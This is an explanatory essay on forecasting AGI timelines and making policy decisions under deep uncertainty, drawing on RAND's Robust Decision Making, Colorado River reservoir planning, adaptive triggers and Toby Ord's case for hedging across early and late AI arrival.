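Some of this evidence arrived in 2026. Levent Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion in their computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This counts against the strongest claims that current systems can't produce new ideas, although mathematics is unusually easy to check. METR's finding that AI had sped up research at Anthropic is also evidence about takeoff. Sarma and colleagues had warned that AI might have to do a growing share of research just to maintain the old pace of progress, so it is better to measure the speed of progress than AI's share of the research.

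People's impressions of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute for measurement. In a 2025 METR experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, but they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but this gap is still a reason to distrust surveys of how useful people find AI.

Cruxes also need definitions. Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls it slow if that takes decades or longer. Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a few years, the takeoff would not be slow by Bostrom's definition, but it could be by Christiano's.

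### Combining rival models

A forecaster who can't settle the capability crux doesn't have to pick a side. She can treat each answer as a separate model, give it a weight according to how likely she thinks it is to be right, and average the models' forecasts. Here is an invented example for AGI by the end of 2032:

| Model | Weight | Chance of AGI by then | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods are enough | 40% | 70% | 28% |
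| They need some new ideas | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| AI needs a completely new approach | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |

Her forecast is about 34%. She should average the models' probabilities rather than their dates. If one model predicts 2030 and another predicts 2050, the average date is 2040, which may be unlikely under both models.

She can also use the mixture to update her forecast when news arrives. Suppose she will soon learn whether the next generation of AI can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. The three models, in the order of the table, give this an 80%, 40% and 10% chance. If it can, she multiplies each model's weight by the corresponding chance and scales the products to add up to 100%. The weights become 64%, 32% and 4%, and her forecast rises to about 50%. If it can't, her forecast falls to about 19%. She considers the two outcomes equally likely, so the two forecasts average out to her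 present 34%, as they should.

Some people think AGI will come soon but change the economy slowly. Their disagreement is about diffusion, so their view belongs in her estimate of the next stage and doesn't need a model in this table.

Every model on her list could be wrong, so she might set aside a weight of 10% for something she hasn't thought of and give AGI a 10% chance in that case. This would lower her forecast only from 34% to 32%. But if her forecast had been 99% under all three models, the same allowance would have lowered it to 90%.

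## Making decisions when no forecast is agreed

A forecaster with three rival models of AI can average them into a single probability, but only if she is willing to choose the weights. A government's ministers may never agree on those weights. One minister may believe that today's methods will lead to AGI and another that they won't, yet both have to vote on the same budget. They could look for a plan that would work reasonably well across the range of possible outcomes, rather than keep arguing about which outcome will happen.

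In the usual approach, which RAND calls "predict-then-act", planners agree on a forecast, then choose the plan that would be best if that forecast came true. RAND objects that this makes experts overconfident and excludes other people from the discussion. Planners can instead start with the plans, find the futures in which each would fail, and look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures.

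### Three plans in two worlds

Suppose the ministers are deciding how to train office workers. In a fast world, AI does half of all knowledge work by 2032. In a slow world, that takes until the 2050s. Plan A spends the whole budget on short retraining courses, plan B spends it on four-year degrees, and plan C pays for one-year courses that students can later combine into a degree. The table gives invented benefits for each plan, in billions of dollars. A plan's regret in a given world is how much smaller its benefit is than that of the best plan for that world.

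| Plan | Benefit if fast | Benefit if slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: retraining | 10 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| B: degrees | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| C: one-year courses | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A minister who was sure of the future would never choose plan C, because in each world some other plan does better. But C has the smallest worst-case regret, which is 3, compared with 7 and 9 for the other plans.

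Plan C also does well if the ministers think in probabilities. If the fast world has a chance of p, the expected values are:

- Plan A: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p
- Plan B: p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 8p
- Plan C: 7

C beats B when p is above 25%, and beats A when p is below 62.5%. A minister who puts p at 30% and a colleague who puts it at 60% should therefore both vote for C. They need to agree only that p lies within that range, not on its exact value.

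Ministers whose probability for the fast world is just outside the range lose little by agreeing to plan C. At 20%, plan B is worth 7.4, which is 0.4 more than C. At 70%, plan A is worth 7.6, which is 0.6 more than C. But a minister who is 95% sure of the fast world would give up 2.6 by agreeing to C, and has good reason to keep arguing.

### How Robust Decision Making works

Real plans face more than two possible worlds. Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making around 2000 to test plans against hundreds or thousands of them. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough*, contrast it with older scenario planning, which typically used two or three stories about the future. In outline, it works like this:

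1. Planners propose several plans and decide what would count as success.
2. They build a computer model of the system and run each plan through it many times, varying everything they are unsure about.
3. They look for what the failures of each plan have in common.
4. They revise the plans to deal with those weaknesses, or invent new ones, and run the model again.
5. They show the remaining trade-offs to the people who have to decide.

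An early study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and both together as ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Their model simulated a varied population of energy users, whose choices affected the economy and therefore one another's later choices. The researchers knew some inputs well, such as the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide in the air, but had only a range of values for others, such as the effect of energy costs on economic growth.

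A search program picked 1,611 combinations to represent the rest, because there were far too many to test them all. Robalino and Lempert focused on the five inputs that mattered most to the decision and compared the plans by their regret. Adding a subsidy to the tax could help if users had different preferences and either the technology's returns increased as it spread or people learned about it by adopting it. In studies like this one, planners also search the untested combinations for cases that would overturn the recommendation.

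Robalino and Lempert still used probabilities. They worked out which plan would be better at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that behaved in these ways. The combined plan was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. People can use this result, like the limits of 25% and 62.5% in the training example, to see which disagreements about probability would change the decision.

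### The Colorado River

The US Bureau of Reclamation has used these methods to plan how to run Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the two main reservoirs on the Colorado River, after 2026. About forty million people depend on the river. Its natural flow averaged 14.6 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 2024 but only 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024, and nobody knows how much further it will fall. (An acre-foot is the amount of water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot.)

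The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes 400 possible futures for the river, each a sequence of yearly flows up to 2060:

| Source of the futures | Number |
|---|---|
| Flows since 1988, replayed from different starting years | 36 |
| Climate model projections | 64 |
| A long-term drying trend with more variable flows | 100 |
| Reshuffled years from a severe sixteenth-century drought | 50 |
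| Climate model flows arranged in ancient patterns of wet and dry years | 150 |

Average flows in these futures range from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year. About half are below the river's average since 1988, and about a tenth are below 11 million.

The bureau ran each proposed set of operating rules through the futures and checked in how many of them it met certain goals. One important threshold is a water level of 3,490 feet in Lake Powell, the minimum for generating electricity at the dam. Zeff (2024) explains that the modellers judged each outcome favourable or not, and chose the futures without first deciding how likely they were. The bureau also looked for the flows that would make each set of rules fail.

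Some options help in many futures. In an earlier study of the same river, researchers found that saving water in cities and on farms and removing salt from groundwater were consistently effective (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012, *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*). Other options, such as desalinating seawater, involved more of a trade-off between costs and benefits.

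But there may be no plan that works in every future. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) warns that if the river becomes critically dry, even unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilise the reservoirs.

The analysis didn't produce an agreement either. After more than four years of consultation with the Bureau of Reclamation, the seven states that share the river still had no long-term consensus. Cohen (2026) reports in *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan* that negotiations had stalled for years. Even with a model's estimate of the water shortage, people still have to decide whose fields should go dry.

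The government still had to act, so on 21 August 2026 it issued operating rules for 2027 and 2028 only, within a ten-year framework that leaves room to change them. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reports that the two reservoirs together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

### Adaptive plans and triggers

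An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, what to watch, and what to do if conditions change. Its triggers are observable events, chosen in advance, that prompt a review or an action.

Thames Estuary 2100 is a project to protect London from flooding for a century. Climate models can't reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* explains that a river wall that is too low would leave historic parts of the city exposed, while one that is too high would waste billions of pounds. A city facing this uncertainty could build foundations strong enough for a tall wall, put a lower one on top, and raise it later if necessary.

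The city then has to decide when to start raising the wall. Suppose the low wall can cope with 60 centimetres of sea-level rise, and raising it takes 15 years. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year, work must start by the time it has risen 45 centimetres. If it rises by two centimetres a year, work must start by the time it has risen 30 centimetres. A trigger therefore has to allow for how quickly conditions might change as well as how long the response takes.

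The ministers with the training budget could similarly start with plan C and move money into retraining if the share of graduates who find office jobs within six months falls by ten percentage points. They would need to decide beforehand who measures the share, and make sure the retraining colleges could take more students.

### RAND's advice on AGI

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments planning for AGI use forecasts to build scenarios rather than to find the best plan for one predicted date. They think governments should prepare for AI scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, including ones in which AGI arrives soon, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely and can't agree on the odds.

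They also want forecasters to link their work to decisions by forecasting how AI would develop under different levels of investment or different agreements with other countries.

Some preparations are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems and setting up ways for countries to cooperate. Others depend on the date. Strict near-term safety rules make sense if AGI may come early, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it will come late. Sarma and colleagues ask governments to state their assumptions about timing and revisit them as evidence arrives.

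The right signal to act on also depends on the policy. If an AI system can help design a dangerous pathogen, governments should respond once it has that ability, without waiting for a company to sell the system. Help for people who lose their jobs can mostly wait for signs of job losses, but governments need to set up the benefits and retraining programmes years earlier.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers that should make planners rethink scenarios in which AGI is far off. Neither had clearly occurred by early December 2026.

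**AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own.** In November the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours, well short of the 80 hours in two working weeks. At the recent rate of doubling, they would reach 80 hours in five to six months. But a model with a 27-hour horizon will sometimes finish longer projects, and the trigger doesn't specify how often AI must succeed. A lenient judge might decide that a single impressive project already meets it.

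The threshold is that AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's estimate for its own research in August was 26%, about half the threshold, though the share had been rising fast and may have grown since.

A planner who waited for these two events would have missed some of the year's most important evidence. In November, METR's finding that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic led several forecasters to expect advanced AI much sooner, but it met neither trigger. Sarma and colleagues do recommend monitoring how much AI accelerates AI research, which they consider the most relevant early sign of rapid gains.

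They also warn against treating triggers as trip wires that automatically set off a particular response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People argue about what such events mean, and the best response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. This is a good reason not to write a complete emergency law in 2026 that takes effect automatically in 2029.

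Governments may have failed to respond to earlier milestones partly because they had never committed themselves to doing anything. They could make a review automatic without deciding the response in advance. For example, a law could require ministers to meet within two weeks of a trigger and publish their decision within six.

### Hedging across timelines

People who can't agree on when AI will arrive can also divide their effort between preparing for early and late arrival. Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, recommends putting somewhat more effort into the early case than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then.

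Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on preparing for AI and thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will come early. It can fund emergency plans, which help only if AI comes early, or new university departments, which help only if it comes late. Suppose also that each doubling of the money for either purpose adds the same benefit if AI comes when that spending can help. The best split is then $2 million for emergency plans and $8 million for departments. If a doubling does twice as much good in the early case, because few others have prepared for it, the best split still funds both, with about $3.3 million for emergency plans and $6.7 million for departments.

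Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be betting on early arrival when they should only be hedging against it.

One of his examples is writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to write and publish it. When he wrote the essay, he gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If its arrival would make the book worthless, the book's expected value falls by only a fifth. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

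The same calculation works for any slow project. If there is a chance q that AI arrives before the project produces results, the project has to be worth more than 1/(1 − q) times as much as the best quick alternative. That threshold is 1.25 times if the chance is 20%, and 2.5 times if it is 60%. Ord points out that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so some slow projects would still be worth choosing at 60%. New research fields and organisations can also grow for years. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to give to charity, now has more than 10,000 members.

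Another reason to favour quick work, Ord notes, is that fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so an extra person can do more good today. For some kinds of work, this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

Late arrival also calls for different plans. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, and the leading AI companies may be different, so Ord advises people who plan for later dates to rely less on today's leading politicians and companies. He also advises them to avoid predictions that would discredit them if AI takes longer than expected.

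Some people argue for spending heavily to prepare for a technology's early arrival, because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues think this argument often holds for testing and monitoring, which are useful in any case, but they point out that, taken far enough, it can justify almost any precaution. Badly designed rules could protect large companies from competition and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted because of them.

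### Choosing the futures

A plan can look robust because its planners left out the futures in which it fails. Suppose a plan for managing a river fails in 40 of 400 futures, or 10%. If the planners add 100 futures with severe droughts and the plan fails in all of them, its failure rate rises to 28% without any change in the river itself.

The bureau had to make choices of this kind. One of its sources contained 5,600 possible futures. Before picking 150, the bureau removed 996 that had very high flows, because it considered those flows dubious and wanted to avoid making the whole set too wet. That may be sensible, but someone worried about floods might have kept some of the 996.

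For half of the 400 futures, the bureau also used a program that repeatedly picked the future least like those already in the set. This is a good way to find unusual conditions that could break a plan, but it makes the set a poor guide to how often those conditions will occur. A tenth of the futures are extremely dry, but this does not mean there is a 10% chance of an extremely dry future.

The problem is worse for AI because economists don't have an agreed model of what it will do to jobs. Hydrologists disagree about how much water will flow into the Colorado, but they largely agree on what happens to a reservoir when more water leaves than enters. A computer could produce ten thousand futures that all assume AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and a plan that succeeded in every one might still fail badly if AI spread faster. Planners should therefore ask people who disagree about the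 model to contribute futures, and invite critics to look for one in which the preferred plan fails.

### Hidden probabilities

Planners who choose the plan that succeeds in the most futures are in effect treating those futures as equally likely. In 1972, Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues acknowledged that their measure of robustness gives the same answers as assigning every possibility an equal probability and caring only about whether the result is acceptable. Treating possibilities as equally likely is the principle of indifference, and its answers change when people divide up the possibilities differently.

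The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) cautions that measuring risk by the percentage of futures in which something goes wrong has limits under deep uncertainty. The same limits apply to a robustness score based on the percentage of futures in which things go well.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest avoiding this problem by counting probability estimates instead of futures. In the committee imagined earlier, each member has their own precise probabilities, all consistent with the evidence. A plan is robust if most members expect it to do well enough. This gives moderate members a say, whereas the cautious rule lets the most pessimistic member decide.

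Someone might object that this only moves the hidden probabilities up a level. If a minister gives each of two members a 50% chance of being right, and their forecasts are 20% and 60%, she is committed to a forecast of 40%, and her uncertainty is no longer deep. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that perhaps no member is right. If the evidence is vague, the correct response may be a vague belief that only the whole committee can represent. Then the share of members who approve of a plan would not be a probability.

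They aren't sure how convincing this reply is. Researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests there are correct ones to find. The reply also doesn't help planners who count futures, since exactly one future will happen.

Planners can avoid much of this difficulty by using the many futures to find the conditions under which each plan fails, rather than choosing a plan by its score. They can then ask how likely those conditions would have to be to change the decision. In the training example, the decision would change if the probability was below 25% or above 62.5%. This method still uses probabilities, but it does so openly, and people may find it easier to agree on a rough range than on a single number.

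### The case for "good enough"

*What Makes A Good Decision* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing as an alternative to maximising expected value when people can't estimate the probabilities well. A person decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest range of conditions.

The philosopher John Broome takes the opposite view about climate policy. He accepts that the evidence doesn't determine exact probabilities, but thinks governments should make their best guess and maximise expected value anyway. But a plan can be the best according to one guess and terrible according to another that fits the evidence equally well. If the ministers give the fast world a 65% chance, plan A beats plan C by 7.2 to 7, but if they give it 30%, A is worth only 4.4. By choosing A, they would risk a large loss for a small gain.

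Broome could answer that a minister who takes an estimate of 30% seriously should already have lowered her own below 65%. This is a strong reply, but only if she can put a weight on each estimate.

Robust satisficing also has a drawback, because it ignores how far a result is above or below the standard. Suppose "good enough" means a benefit of at least 6. One plan gives 6.1 in both worlds, while another gives 50 in the fast world and 5.9 in the slow one. Robust satisficing favours the first plan because it meets the standard in both worlds. But the second has a higher expected value if the fast world has more than about a 0.5% chance, and almost nobody would reject it to avoid a possible shortfall of 0.1.

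A fixed standard makes more sense when results become much worse past some threshold. Glen Canyon Dam, which holds back Lake Powell, can't generate electricity once the water falls too low, and humanity can't recover from extinction. Most decisions about schools or taxes have no such threshold, so just missing a standard is only slightly worse than just meeting it.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing, which means choosing a plan that is "good enough", by comparing it with voting. Suppose 60% of a committee prefers a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If somebody proposes two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split 30% to 30%, and the tax wins with 40%. Approval voting, in which members vote for every option they find acceptable, can avoid this. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, while choosing the plan that the largest number of members think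 is best works like an ordinary election.

This argument works only if the standard stays fixed. Researchers who use Robust Decision Making usually define a good result as one with low regret, and regret depends on which other plans are available. Suppose someone proposes a plan D for the training budget, with a benefit of 15 in the fast world and nothing in the slow one. The largest regrets become 7 for plan A, 14 for B, 8 for C and 9 for D. A minister who minimises the largest regret would switch from C to A because D was added, even though she rejects D. With a fixed standard of 6, C would still be the only plan that is good enough in both worlds.

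Lempert and two colleagues defended judging options by regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is more important that irrelevant options don't change the choice. They add that a catastrophe nobody could have prevented is still a catastrophe, even though the regret would be zero.

Their argument gives a reason to prefer fixed standards to regret, but it doesn't refute Broome, because expected value also ranks A against C the same way whether or not plan D is added. They also concede that other voting methods might be better than approval voting and need no standard. A plan can meet the standard in every world and still be worse than another plan in all of them, so they suggest using the standard to narrow the choice and then rejecting any plan that another beats in every world.

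We also can't yet check whether these methods lead to better long-term decisions, because they are only a few decades old and the studies that Mogensen and Thorstad mention looked at how people use the tools and what they think of them. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* makes the more modest claim that the methods are useful rules of thumb for institutions facing many kinds of problem. But it notes that large groups may struggle to agree on what counts as satisfactory. The states along the Colorado River would have to agree on how large a water shortage is acceptable before they could look for a plan that stays within that limit.

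### When events outrun the review

An adaptive plan works only if there is enough time between the trigger and the danger to measure the change, wait for the next review, make a decision and carry it out.

Suppose a government wants new safety rules in force before AI can complete projects that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. It needs 18 months to pass the rules and hire inspectors. If AI time horizons double every seven months, the government would need to start when they reach about 340 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, starting at 340 hours would leave only about nine months, so the government would need to start at about 63 hours. At that faster pace, time horizons would grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to 63 hours in four to five months.

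Annual reviews could make this much worse. At the faster rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If they passed 340 hours the day after a review, they would pass 2,000 hours almost three months before the next one. Measurement adds further delay, and if AI outgrows the tests, nobody may be able to tell exactly when it crossed a threshold.

Sarma and colleagues accept that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time, but admit that events could overtake many of the preparations they propose. They conclude that governments should start now and prioritize whatever they can do quickly.

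To handle the fastest futures, a government has to prepare its response before it notices the danger. It needs inspectors who already know how to test AI systems, legal powers that it can use within days, and officials who have rehearsed using those powers. It can also set its triggers to go off early and accept some false alarms, as long as they do much less harm than responding too late.
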